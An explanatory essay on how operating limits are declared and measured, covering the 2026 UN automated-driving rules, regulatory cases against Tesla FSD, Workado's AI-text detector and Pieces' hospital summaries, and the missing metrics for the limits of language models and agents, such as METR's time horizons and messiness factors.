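On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted a regulation for automated driving systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The forum belongs to UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, but countries such as Japan, China and the United States also take part. The forum adopted two versions of the regulation because countries belong to different treaties.

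The first version, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It covers systems that do all the driving, whereas UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver assistance. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the draft on 30 July, when the number 185 was still provisional. The draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the members object within six months.

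The second version is a global technical regulation. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, each country that has signed the relevant treaty is expected to start incorporating all or part of the regulation into national law, or explain why it can't. In January 2026, China's representative said her country's own regulation would build on the draft and add more detailed provisions.

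According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, manufacturers' description of an ODD must cover its geographic limits, the type and condition of the roads, speed limits, weather, lighting, other road users and the traffic context. The draft's performance requirements are general and qualitative, such as the requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision".

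The UN texts do not yet provide a common way to organise these descriptions. A UNECE list of topics for later work includes "ODD description taxonomy" among those the original versions did not address. Manufacturers can use ISO 34503, but an authority comparing two applications may still find that they classify weather conditions differently.

A guidance document, still a draft in late 2026, will explain how to define an ODD and what evidence to provide. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the forum was due to consider it in November and might adopt it in March 2027. The guidance is not meant to add requirements. One UNECE proposal would make clear that the guidance's examples aren't compulsory and that authorities should judge each safety case on its own merits. A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe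 enough for a particular use.

*ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), from the University of Warwick's WMG department, proposes wording that covers links between the values of conditions as well as between the conditions themselves. A manufacturer would then have to consider, for example, that a system might cope with 5 mm/h of rain at night but not with 10 mm/h. A UNECE status report lists examples and metrics for driving outside the ODD as ongoing work, so the forum adopted the rules before agreeing guidance on how to recognise that a vehicle has left its ODD.

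### Is the road a laboratory?

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, criticises the European rules for moving part of the test onto public roads. He argues that because regulators can't fully inspect these systems, they have limited where the vehicles may operate, tested the whole system's behaviour instead of its components, and kept monitoring the system after approval. In his view, this removes the boundary between testing a vehicle and using it, so the public become subjects in an experiment, and the approval process "never resolves the uncertainties and risks".

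Regulators accept that approval can't depend on tests alone. The European regulation requires safety documents because the systems are complex. At UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) sessions, Japan's representative said that the UN drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. UN News (2026) reports that vehicles must also record safety-relevant data and drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, supports the new rules but expects the real test to come from use. In FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), its advocacy director calls for close monitoring and continued refinement.

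The Cardington work gives regulators a good argument. A fixed test at, say, 10 mm/h would check the system in one kind of rain, and a pass would reveal little about how it handles rain with different drops. Since no test site has all the weather a vehicle will meet, some learning on the road is unavoidable. But this also supports Eriksson's description, because if a limit is still uncertain when the authority approves the vehicle, passengers and other road users bear the risk while the manufacturer learns more.

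The monitoring can correct a weather limit only if it records the weather in the same terms as the limit. Under the European rules, as Ciuffo and colleagues describe them, the manufacturer must report serious collisions without delay, other urgent safety problems within a month, and the system's overall performance every year. The first notice of a collision should include the time and satellite coordinates. An investigator could use these to look up the rainfall in weather radar records, but the records give an average over an area, which might be far from the rate at the vehicle.

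The authority also needs to know how long vehicles drove in similar rain without a collision. Five collisions in heavy rain would be alarming after 1,000 hours in such conditions, but much less so after a million. The guidance expects annual reports to include total distance and operating time, but a total that mixes wet and dry hours would not show how many were in heavy rain. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed amendments to the UN rules that would, according to UNECE, define the classes of reportable events in more objective and measurable terms. For weather limits, manufacturers would also need to report the hours driven in each grade of rain, using the averaging time and area from their ODD.

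## What did claims with unmeasured limits allow?

Since 2024, regulators have challenged three American companies over AI systems they advertised with few or no limits. Tesla wrote that its driving software could handle whiteout conditions. Workado advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, and Pieces Technologies told hospitals that its summaries of patients' records had less than one severe error per 100,000. Each claim depended on a condition or category that had no agreed metric, so buyers had to rely on the company to know where the claim stopped being true.

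### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. It relies only on cameras. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and introduced a degradation detection system, a runtime monitor that should detect when the cameras are not working well enough and warn the driver.

Tesla's public statements placed hardly any visibility limits on FSD. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter the regulator sent to Tesla on 2 July, lists 15 of these statements. One Tesla post reads "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video that said FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. On its website, Tesla promised a system that "Drives for You". A footnote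 in smaller print added that drivers must actively supervise it and that it does "not make the vehicle autonomous".

NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in which a Tesla entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), one of the cars killed a pedestrian and another crash involved a reported injury. By 18 March 2026 the agency had identified nine such crashes, still with one death, and it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the notice that opened this analysis, lists six more recent incidents that might be related.

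NHTSA found that in the crashes it had reviewed, the monitor did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 42 metres before braking, so a warning in the last second comes too late.

Tesla has since changed the monitor. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it, which suggests it would not have helped in the other six. When NHTSA closed the first stage of the investigation, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

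A maker should improve its product after a death, but Tesla's update may also have moved the point at which the car warns its driver. Tesla had never published that point, so outsiders couldn't tell whether or how far it had moved. By contrast, a British shipowner in 1876 could put his load line wherever he liked, but he had to paint it where people on the quay could see it.

In 2024 Tesla also changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked why, and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers. It has also asked how Tesla reduced false alarms and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether the monitor then missed more real cases. Raising an alert's threshold usually reduces false alarms and increases missed cases, so a software update can change the system's practical limit without Tesla changing its public statements.

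### What counts as reduced visibility?

NHTSA had to define the condition for its own investigation. It chose circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear, such as dust or a light source, and that "inhibit the vehicle partial automation system from properly classifying objects" or the path ahead. It notes that wipers and headlights may be able to clear general rain and darkness.

This definition suits an investigator, because it covers whatever impairs the cameras and does not depend on human eyesight. But under it, nobody can tell whether visibility was reduced without first knowing whether FSD was performing poorly, and a driver looking through the windscreen can't know that in time. A declared limit would need a description of the condition that people can apply before they know how the system performed.

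In the letter, NHTSA also requests the numbers needed to define such a limit, which it calls the system's "operating envelope". Tesla must give the greatest distances at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear light, fog, smoke and glare. For conditions that can vary in severity, it must include any known measure, such as visibility range or fog density. It must also distinguish between conditions in which FSD keeps driving, those in which it hands over to the driver, and those it can't recognise. If Tesla has no measurements, it must explain how and why it expects performance to differ from that in ideal conditions.

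NHTSA also asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model. Like the totals in European annual reports, these figures won't separate driving in fog, dust or glare from other driving.

### Tesla's answer and the driver's job

FIPA's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* covers a separate NHTSA investigation. It reports that Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it has repeatedly told drivers the system can't drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times. The article also reports that many drivers in accidents said their cars had given no warning before behaving erratically.

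Tesla also defends its cameras. Musk told the editor of the news site Electrek that combining ordinary radar with cameras makes the signal worse and that cameras alone would be safer. He conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better still, but said no such radar existed. In April 2025 Tesla announced that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare.

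Supervision is a real safeguard, since a driver can usually see fog. But the instruction to supervise makes the driver responsible and doesn't specify which conditions are dangerous. Together, the posts and the footnote claim that the car works in all conditions, provided the driver takes over when the system fails. No crash could disprove this claim, because every crash would also count as the driver's failure to supervise.

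The driver may also lack the information to do this job. In low sun or thin dust, a person might still see the car ahead after the cameras have stopped detecting it, and a system that keeps driving without an alert appears to be working normally. NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

### Who can see the evidence?

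Tesla holds most of the evidence about FSD's limits. The company told NHTSA that problems with its data and labels had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency thinks some went unreported as a result. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office published a letter warning that if a severe crash destroys the car's communication equipment, Tesla's automatic reporting system receives no data, so some of the worst crashes may be missing from the company's safety figures.

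NHTSA can demand documents, but the public often can't read them. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire reply, so no public version exists. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) asks the agency to protect marked information about eight reported incidents. US law allows such requests for confidential business information, and some of these files may contain real trade secrets. But a buyer can't learn how FSD performs in fog from a file that only the regulator can read.

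One of the documents Tesla handed over is titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA believes it bears on Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system and has asked for the tests and internal messages behind it. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) says the document almost certainly contains Tesla's own analysis of crashes that radar could prevent, but this is a guess from the title, as Electrek admits it doesn't know what the document contains.

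Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer, but it asked for more time on eight of the 24 requests, including those about the radar document, the crashes and the driver alerts. NHTSA moved the deadline for these eight to 23 September in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). An engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall. Public records showed no recall over reduced visibility by early December.

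Redactions have also made later crashes hard to interpret. In *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, Popa (2026) describes two cases in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from the US reports, and the Dutch approval file is sealed. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) also had to work from redacted federal records for *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. Readers of the public reports can't rule out visibility as a factor in these five crashes, though it may have played no part.

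### Workado's 98 percent

Workado sold a tool that labelled text as written by a person or an AI. According to a notice from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025), the company claimed the tool was more than 98% accurate "across all types of text" from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. In October 2023, Workado allegedly stated on its website that the training data included "online blogs, wikipedia, essays, and more".

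The FTC alleged that the model was trained only for academic writing. According to the summary of the complaint in Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025), the training data consisted of academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT. The FTC said independent testers found the model just 53% accurate on general-purpose text.

Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* quotes the complaint as saying that Workado did not create, train or fine-tune the model. Workado also had not tested whether the accuracy would hold for the marketing copy and other plain text that its customers usually submitted. When a company builds a product around another company's model, it can easily leave out a limit that matters to the model's maker.

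An average can hide this kind of limit. Suppose that a detector is right about 98% of academic texts and 53% of all others. If a share *p* of the test texts is academic, its overall accuracy is:

0.98*p* + 0.53(1 − *p*)

The result is 98% with only academic texts, 75.5% with an even mixture, and 57.5% when one text in ten is academic. A tester can therefore raise or lower the score by changing the mixture, without falsifying any results. The description "all types of text" leaves out how common each type was in the test, although it sounds complete.

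The 53% figure also needs a definition. The FTC's press release describes it as the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content, but Truth in Advertising describes it as the share of AI-generated text, 53.2%, that the detector identified correctly. Suppose a test contains 1,000 texts by people and 1,000 by AI. If 53.2% is the accuracy on all of them, the detector classifies 1,064 correctly, barely better than chance. If 53.2% applies only to the AI texts and the detector never flags a human text, it classifies 1,532 correctly, or 76.6%. An FTC official's comparison with a coin toss, quoted in Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims*, fits only the first case. Both results are far below 98%.

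This was the easiest of the three claims for an outsider to check, because anyone could collect texts of known origin and submit them to the detector. But ordinary customers used the detector because they didn't know who had written a text, so they usually couldn't notice a wrong answer.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations (FTC, *Decision and Order*, 2025). Under the final order of August 2025, it may make claims about how well such a product works only if they are not misleading and it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them when it makes them. The FTC also required it to keep that evidence and to email eligible customers about the settlement. A company that needs evidence before it advertises can't wait until someone challenges a claim and then look for favourable test conditions.

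### A severe error, by whose definition?

Pieces Technologies sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records for doctors and nurses. In August 2023, the company announced that the software had written a million summaries for more than 72,000 patients (Pieces Technologies, 2023). One line of the press release gives a "hallucination rate of <.001", and another gives a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1%. A hallucination is a statement that the AI has made up. Both limits are 0.1%, but the first appears to cover all hallucinations and the second only severe ones.

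Pieces later advertised a severe hallucination rate of less than 0.001%, or one in 100,000. According to Goodwin's *Texas AG Enters Into Settlement With Provider of Gen AI Tools* (2024), it allegedly marketed the same figure for its "critical hallucination rate". This figure is a hundred times lower than the 2023 one, although the two look almost identical without the percent sign. In a million summaries, the 2023 rate would allow up to 1,000 severe errors and the later rate up to 10. The software may have improved, since the chief executive said in 2023 that the error rate was falling rapidly.

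The rate of severe hallucinations has no definite meaning until someone has said which errors are severe and whether to count them per summary or per sentence. The table uses invented results to show how much these choices matter. In this example, reviewers read 1,000 summaries of 20 statements each and find 200 unsupported statements, spread over 150 summaries. They consider ten of these statements severe, each in a different summary, and none has harmed a patient.

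| What the reviewers count | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with an unsupported statement | 1,000 summaries | 15% |
| Unsupported statements | 20,000 statements | 1% |
| Summaries with a severe error | 1,000 summaries | 1% |
| Severe errors | 20,000 statements | 0.05% |
| Errors that harmed a patient | 1,000 summaries | 0% |

All five rates are correct. A company that defines "severe" as "harmed a patient" could advertise a perfect record, and a hospital would have no reason to suspect that a rival company's 1% rate came from summaries of the same quality. None of the rates includes omissions, although a summary that leaves out an allergy could be more dangerous than one that invents a minor symptom.

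Researchers don't agree on the numerator either. *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases* counts the share of cases with at least one hallucinated item, including any recommendation that conflicts with current clinical guidelines. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) is more lenient about inferences. It accepts a diagnosis that nobody stated if a trained clinician would infer it from the symptoms, but it always counts an invented drug or dose as a hallucination.

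The choice can even change which product seems best. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* compared five language models on questions about orthodontics. Hallucinations of any kind were seven times as common as errors with clinical consequences. The models differed by 27 percentage points on the first measure but by only 6 on the second, where the researchers could not distinguish any two of them. Almost all the consequential errors came from questions with a made-up premise, partly because of the scoring rules. A company that left such questions out of its test could therefore report a much lower rate of consequential errors.

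Severity can be defined without a physical unit. Abridge, another company that sells AI for clinical notes, grades an unsupported claim as "major" if most clinicians would agree that it would probably negatively affect care if left uncorrected, or has a non-trivial chance of causing substantial harm. This still depends on judgement, and two clinicians may disagree about what is non-trivial. But a hospital can ask its own doctors to grade a hundred errors using the definition and measure how often they agree.

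### What Texas required of Pieces

Even with a good definition, a hospital would have had difficulty confirming Pieces' advertised rate. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one summary in 100,000 has a severe error, reviewers would need to read about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At two minutes per summary, this would take 10,000 hours, more than five years of full-time work for one clinician. Reviewers would also need access to confidential patient records. The 2023 press release quotes a hospital's chief medical officer on the low percentage of edits that clinicians made, but edits are a weak proxy for errors because busy doctors can overlook mistakes and leave them uncorrected.

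The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated the claims under the state's law against deceptive trade practices and announced a settlement in September 2024. At least four major Texas hospitals had given Pieces live patient data. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) reports that Paxton's office concluded the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have misled hospitals. This finding is weaker than the one against Workado because the published accounts give no corrected rate.

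Pieces paid no penalty. According to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, the agreement runs for five years and requires the company to disclose the meaning and calculation method of any metric it advertises. Pieces must also tell customers the types of data and models it used in training, the product's purpose, and any known or reasonably knowable limitations and misuses.

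The company "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and maintains that it stated its hallucination rate accurately. It says the agreement doesn't mention the safety of its products, and that there is no evidence of any risk to the public. It also says there is no industry-wide classification of hallucinations in hospital summaries, so it spent several years building its own.

This is a reasonable defence against the charge of ignoring an accepted standard, but it doesn't explain how a hospital should have interpreted the number, and a private classification makes a published definition more necessary. The settlement also requires Pieces to make sure hospital staff understand how much to rely on its software. This is useful information, but if a nurse later acts on a false summary, the company can say it warned her. As with FSD, responsibility moves to the user, who needs to know which kinds of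 error to look for.

### Praise, claims and evidence

Under US advertising law, a seller needs no evidence for **puffery**, which is praise so subjective or exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it, such as "the best coffee in town". A seller must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, even if the advertisement only implies the claim. Fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading headline.

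Workado's 98% figure was a factual claim, and so was its statement that the figure held for all types of text. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, a commentary by advertising lawyers, says the claims of broad applicability were deceptive. A company can therefore get into trouble for overstating the conditions under which a score holds, as well as the score itself.

It is less clear how a court would treat "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". If the claim is read literally, a failure on a single foggy road could disprove it. A defence lawyer might reply that nobody takes "all" literally, or that "operate" doesn't mean "operate without help". NHTSA doesn't have to settle this, because it is investigating a possible safety defect, not the advertising. But it has asked Tesla whether each of the 15 statements implies "a higher level of capability or automation than the system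 currently has".

This distinction can reward vagueness. Workado and Pieces attracted attention with numbers that others could challenge. If they had advertised "outstanding accuracy", regulators and customers would have had less to check. A rule that only makes companies justify their numbers may lead some to stop publishing any. The Texas agreement's duty to disclose known limitations is harder to avoid, because it applies even if Pieces never advertises another rate.

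Neither settlement went to trial, so they are better evidence of what regulators object to than of what the law requires.

### Selling before a metric exists

Vague limits also let companies sell useful products before anyone knows how to measure those limits. People often learn what to measure by using a product, as airports did with visibility, so banning sales without a metric could delay the metric. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries by the time of its settlement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The company claimed in 2023 that its software saved each user between 30 minutes and two hours per shift. If the true saving was even half that, hospitals would have lost a great deal of staff time by waiting for the industry to agree on what "severe" means.

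A premature metric can do harm as well. If a regulator had made Tesla declare a visibility limit in metres in 2021, the regulator would probably have used a measure based on human eyesight. Low sun can blind a camera when a person can see for miles, so FSD could have stayed within that limit and still failed to detect the car ahead.

These are good reasons to allow sales without a metric, but they don't justify the advertising in these cases. Workado could have told customers that nobody had tested the detector on marketing copy, even without a scale of text types. Pieces could have printed its own definition of "severe" beside the rate.

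The case for selling early is also much stronger when the buyer bears the risk and can stop using the product. A company that buys a poor text detector can cancel its subscription, but patients don't choose the software that summarises their records, and the pedestrian who died in November 2023 had no say in whether the approaching car was using FSD. Sales figures don't prove that the benefits outweigh these risks. The 5.4 million summaries show that hospitals wanted the product, but the time savings are the company's own estimate, and nobody has published an agreed count of the errors.

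## Which conditions of language models and agents still lack a metric?

Rain limits for driving systems at least have a unit, but developers of language models and agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) tend to limit their claims with words that have none, such as "routine", "complex" or "for trained users". The table lists six conditions that such words refer to and what is missing for each.

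| Condition | What people use instead | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | The time a skilled person needs, or levels on a written scale | The measures disagree, and each predicts success only roughly |
| Ambiguity | Phrases such as "clear instructions" | A definition |
| Novelty | How unusual the task looks | An instrument, since outsiders can't search the training data |
| Messiness | A count of complicating features | A number that predicts performance well |
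| User expertise | Job titles, or "trained users" | A definition |
| Adversarial effort | Attempts, hours or money spent on attacks | Agreement between the measures |

Suppose a manager tells an agent to "clean up the customer list". The agent could delete duplicates, correct spellings or remove everyone who hasn't bought anything for a year. Each job is easy, so a limit on task difficulty would not exclude the request, but two of the three results would be wrong. Even with a good definition of ambiguity, the agent would have no way to measure it, because only the manager knows what she meant.

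The strongest models can handle difficult tasks well and still handle ambiguous ones badly. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. It also says the model is very useful to people who know how to work with it. This is one commentator's opinion, but it shows why "expert users" needs a definition. A tax lawyer who has never used an agent, for example, has expertise in tax law but not in working with agents.

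Attackers' effort can be measured in several ways, such as the number of attempts or the hours of expert time, and the choice can change which of two attacks counts as larger. A safeguard might withstand 10,000 automated attempts and then fail against one skilled person who spends an afternoon on it, making far fewer attempts but using more expert time.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

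The research organisation METR measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks, from picking out a certain type of file by its name (3 seconds) to speeding up a trading program (8 hours). They timed people on most of them, ran 12 leading models from 2019 to 2025 on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each model's results. It can be written as:

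*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the probability of success and *t* is the time a person needs for the task. The model's **time horizon** *h* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Models typically reached 80% success only on tasks four to six times shorter than their horizon. If o3's factor was five, β is 0.86, and the formula gives a success rate of 96% for a 3-minute task, 75% for a 30-minute task and 30% for a 5-hour task.

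The formula assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and fits a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes, and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. So a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 3-minute one, although the formula puts their success rates 21 percentage points apart. A developer who declared a limit of 10 minutes would be setting it where difficulty barely changes.

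A limit in minutes also depends on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on real problems from METR's own software, so a repair that takes a maintainer 20 minutes could take a contractor between 100 minutes and six hours. The AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times better. In another set of software problems, annotators had estimated that four repairs would each take under 15 minutes for an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's testers, who had not done so, took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

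The type of work matters even more. In January, one of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), reported that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but those for using a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a 2025 model, had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. He also mentions a set of freelance software jobs whose prices, which ought to reflect the hours they take, didn't correlate with the model's success rate, for reasons he still doesn't know.

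A time limit for an agent must therefore specify the type of work and the type of person, much as a rainfall limit must specify a time and an area. Even then, a model fails half the tasks at its time horizon, and METR notes that some jobs are worth automating only at 98% reliability or more.

### METR's messiness factors

Kwa and colleagues had the impression that agents did worse when they received no clear feedback or had to go looking for information, so they defined 16 yes-or-no factors to capture such conditions. Two contractors and a researcher scored METR's tasks of a minute or longer, giving each task one point for every factor that applied. For example, a task got a point if its surroundings changed while the agent worked, if the agent had no easy way to check its answer, or if the agent had to coordinate with others in real time.

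Some of the definitions contain numbers but still depend on judgement. One factor applies if a practitioner at the 20th percentile of the field would be more than 20% likely to make a permanent mistake in the first half of the work. The raters estimated that likelihood without watching any such practitioners.

The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16. Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length predicted, and each extra point reduced the success rate by roughly 8%. The score explained about a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained. No task scored above 8, so much ambitious work is outside the messiness scale's own operating envelope. Kwa and colleagues estimate, for example, that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

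Adding up the points treats all factors as equally important. The task of speeding up a busy online shop might get four points because it comes from real life, the traffic keeps changing, the cause of a slowdown is hard to identify, and the agent must look for information. A game might also get four points because it has an opponent that exploits errors, a limited number of guesses, an unusual rule and a hidden scoring method. The two tasks have the same score but share no factors, and an agent could easily do well on one and very badly on the other.

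A small experiment in the same paper shows that human intuition about messiness can fail to predict how a model performs. METR took a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of documents and made it messier by giving the files meaningless names and no longer saying which document to look in. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned the "AR report", but the document was called the "ARA report", so the model often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. Without this hint, it searched more widely.

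Critics and defenders of METR have drawn opposite lessons from the factors. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the study exceeded 30% on the messier half of the tasks, and argues this should have been the headline. Kwa and colleagues stress that progress was equally fast on both halves. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025, whether the tasks were messy or not. Both can be right, since the first point is about the level of performance and the second is about its growth. The 30% figure is now only of historical interest, because much stronger models have replaced the ones in the study.

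The factors may also be out of date. Kwa and colleagues chose them partly because they believed models of the time struggled with them, and warned that the score would probably predict less well for much earlier or later models. METR's later notes still refer to the 2025 analysis. In March, METR (2026) listed the mix of topics and messiness at each task length among the main sources of uncertainty in its results, which is often a factor of two in either direction. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents' performance drops substantially when METR judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

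### Eighteen scales for one question

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what a task demands without relying on how long people take to do it. They wrote 18 scales, of which eleven cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding what other people believe, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two measure **atypicality**, which is how unusual the task is, and **volume**, which is how much of it there is.

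Each scale runs from 0, where the task makes no such demand, to "5+", which covers level 5 and everything harder. A written description and three example tasks define each level. People can apply the scales, but Zhou and colleagues used a language model after checking that its ratings agreed with people's. The model produced 289,944 ratings for 16,108 questions.

One of the paper's examples is a logic question about five groups. Every A is a B, and every D is an E. Some Bs are Cs, but no C is a D. The model has to work out that nothing follows about A and E. The question might require level 4 in logical reasoning but level 0 in understanding other minds. To predict whether a model will succeed, a tester compares these demands with the model's ability on each scale. A model at level 3 in logical reasoning will probably fail, however well it understands people, and the tester can trace the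 failure to its logical reasoning.

Testers can change the success rate without changing the reasoning. Suppose that a model answers 80% of such questions correctly, and that its errors are independent of each other:

| Version of the test | Logical reasoning | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One open question | Level 4 | 80% |
| The same question with four answers to choose from | Level 4 | 85%, if the model guesses whenever it doesn't know |
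| Ten such questions, all of which must be right | Level 4 | 11% |

The volume scale distinguishes one question from ten. For multiple-choice questions, Zhou and colleagues separately rate how hard the answer is to guess, from 0 to 100. A developer who declares "level 4 logic problems" without these two ratings could truthfully report any of the three success rates.

Atypicality is the closest thing to a scale of novelty. It is meant to account for the possibility that a model may have seen something similar in training and remember the answer. But it is only a proxy, because a rater who sees only the question has to guess how common such questions are. For example, a puzzle that looks strange may have been on a popular website for years.

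Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models on 63 kinds of task, and used the ratings to predict which questions each model would get right. These predictions were better than those of methods that learn patterns from the text of the questions, and the advantage was greatest for new tasks and new benchmarks. That is especially useful in a scale for declaring limits, because a developer has to make promises about tasks that nobody has tested. However, the predictions may still be too inaccurate for, say, a hospital to rely on.

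Zhou and colleagues left the top of the scale open so that better models would not outgrow it, but their labels group everything from level 5 upwards as "5+", which is a problem for current models. The models they tested included OpenAI's o1, which is now old. If today's models handle most of what counted as level 5 in 2025, their limits lie somewhere inside "5+", and locating them will require written descriptions of levels 6 and 7.

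If developers used a newer language model to apply the same descriptions, some ratings might also shift, as particle sizes did when engineers changed their test dust. Developers would then need to name the rating model beside any declared level. The scales also describe only the question, not the person who asks it or someone trying to break the system.

### Two attempts to write the whole envelope

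Another approach is to define the envelope first and develop scales later. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed giving general-purpose AI an operational design domain (ODD) like a car's. She argued that nobody can assess a model for every conceivable use, and that aviation authorities likewise approve a particular design against particular requirements rather than certify a "generic" aircraft.

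Her ODD has five categories:

- the application, such as law, finance or human health
- the users and other people involved, including those who label data or appear in it
- the "vector", meaning the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as a sensor, the training data or the user interface
- protected characteristics, such as age, disability and language
- the assets at stake, such as data, money and computing power

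All five are lists, such as the 17 applications and the nine roles for a "human in the loop". A list can be precise, and anyone can check whether a developer has included "human health", but it doesn't measure differences within a category. "End user" covers both a surgeon and a frightened patient, and "human health" covers both a question about sunscreen and a drug dose for a newborn. Khlaaf encourages organisations to add finer categories of their own.

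Her method for rating risks within the ODD multiplies the severity of a hazard by its probability. An "occasional" hazard, for example, has a probability between one in 1,000 and one in ten. But she considers estimating these probabilities an open problem and leaves it outside the paper's scope.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) defines a five-part "agent operational envelope" for companies. The table illustrates the parts with the paper's example of an agent that looks for money laundering.

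| Part | In the example | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | May flag suspicious payments and file reports, may not approve loans | A list, which anyone can compare with a log of the agent's actions |
| Domain | Money laundering, identity checks and sanctions | A list with debatable borderline cases |
| Safety properties | Never tell customers that the bank has reported them | Rules, some of which need judgement (does a hint count?) |
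| Governance | US financial regulations | Rules, some with numbers, such as a $10,000 reporting threshold |
| Autonomy | Acts alone within its bounds and asks for help when unsure | One of four grades, L0 to L3 |

An agent's envelope is easier to check than Khlaaf's ODD, because an agent acts through software and leaves a record. An agent stays within its envelope if every step it takes is permitted, within the domain and consistent with all the rules. Where a rule sets a numerical limit, testers can try cases just below and just above it, such as payments of $9,999 and $10,001 for a $10,000 limit.

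But the envelope mostly specifies what the agent may do and includes little about when it will do it well. At a Vietnamese bank, Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent of this kind in the background, without letting it make decisions. It handled 27 new customers correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. Simulated tests then showed that a faulty setting removed the accents from Vietnamese names. Checking names against a sanctions list was the agent's job, so no rule about permissions or domain would have excluded these cases. The relevant condition was the spelling of a name, which is easy to observe once somebody thinks of it.

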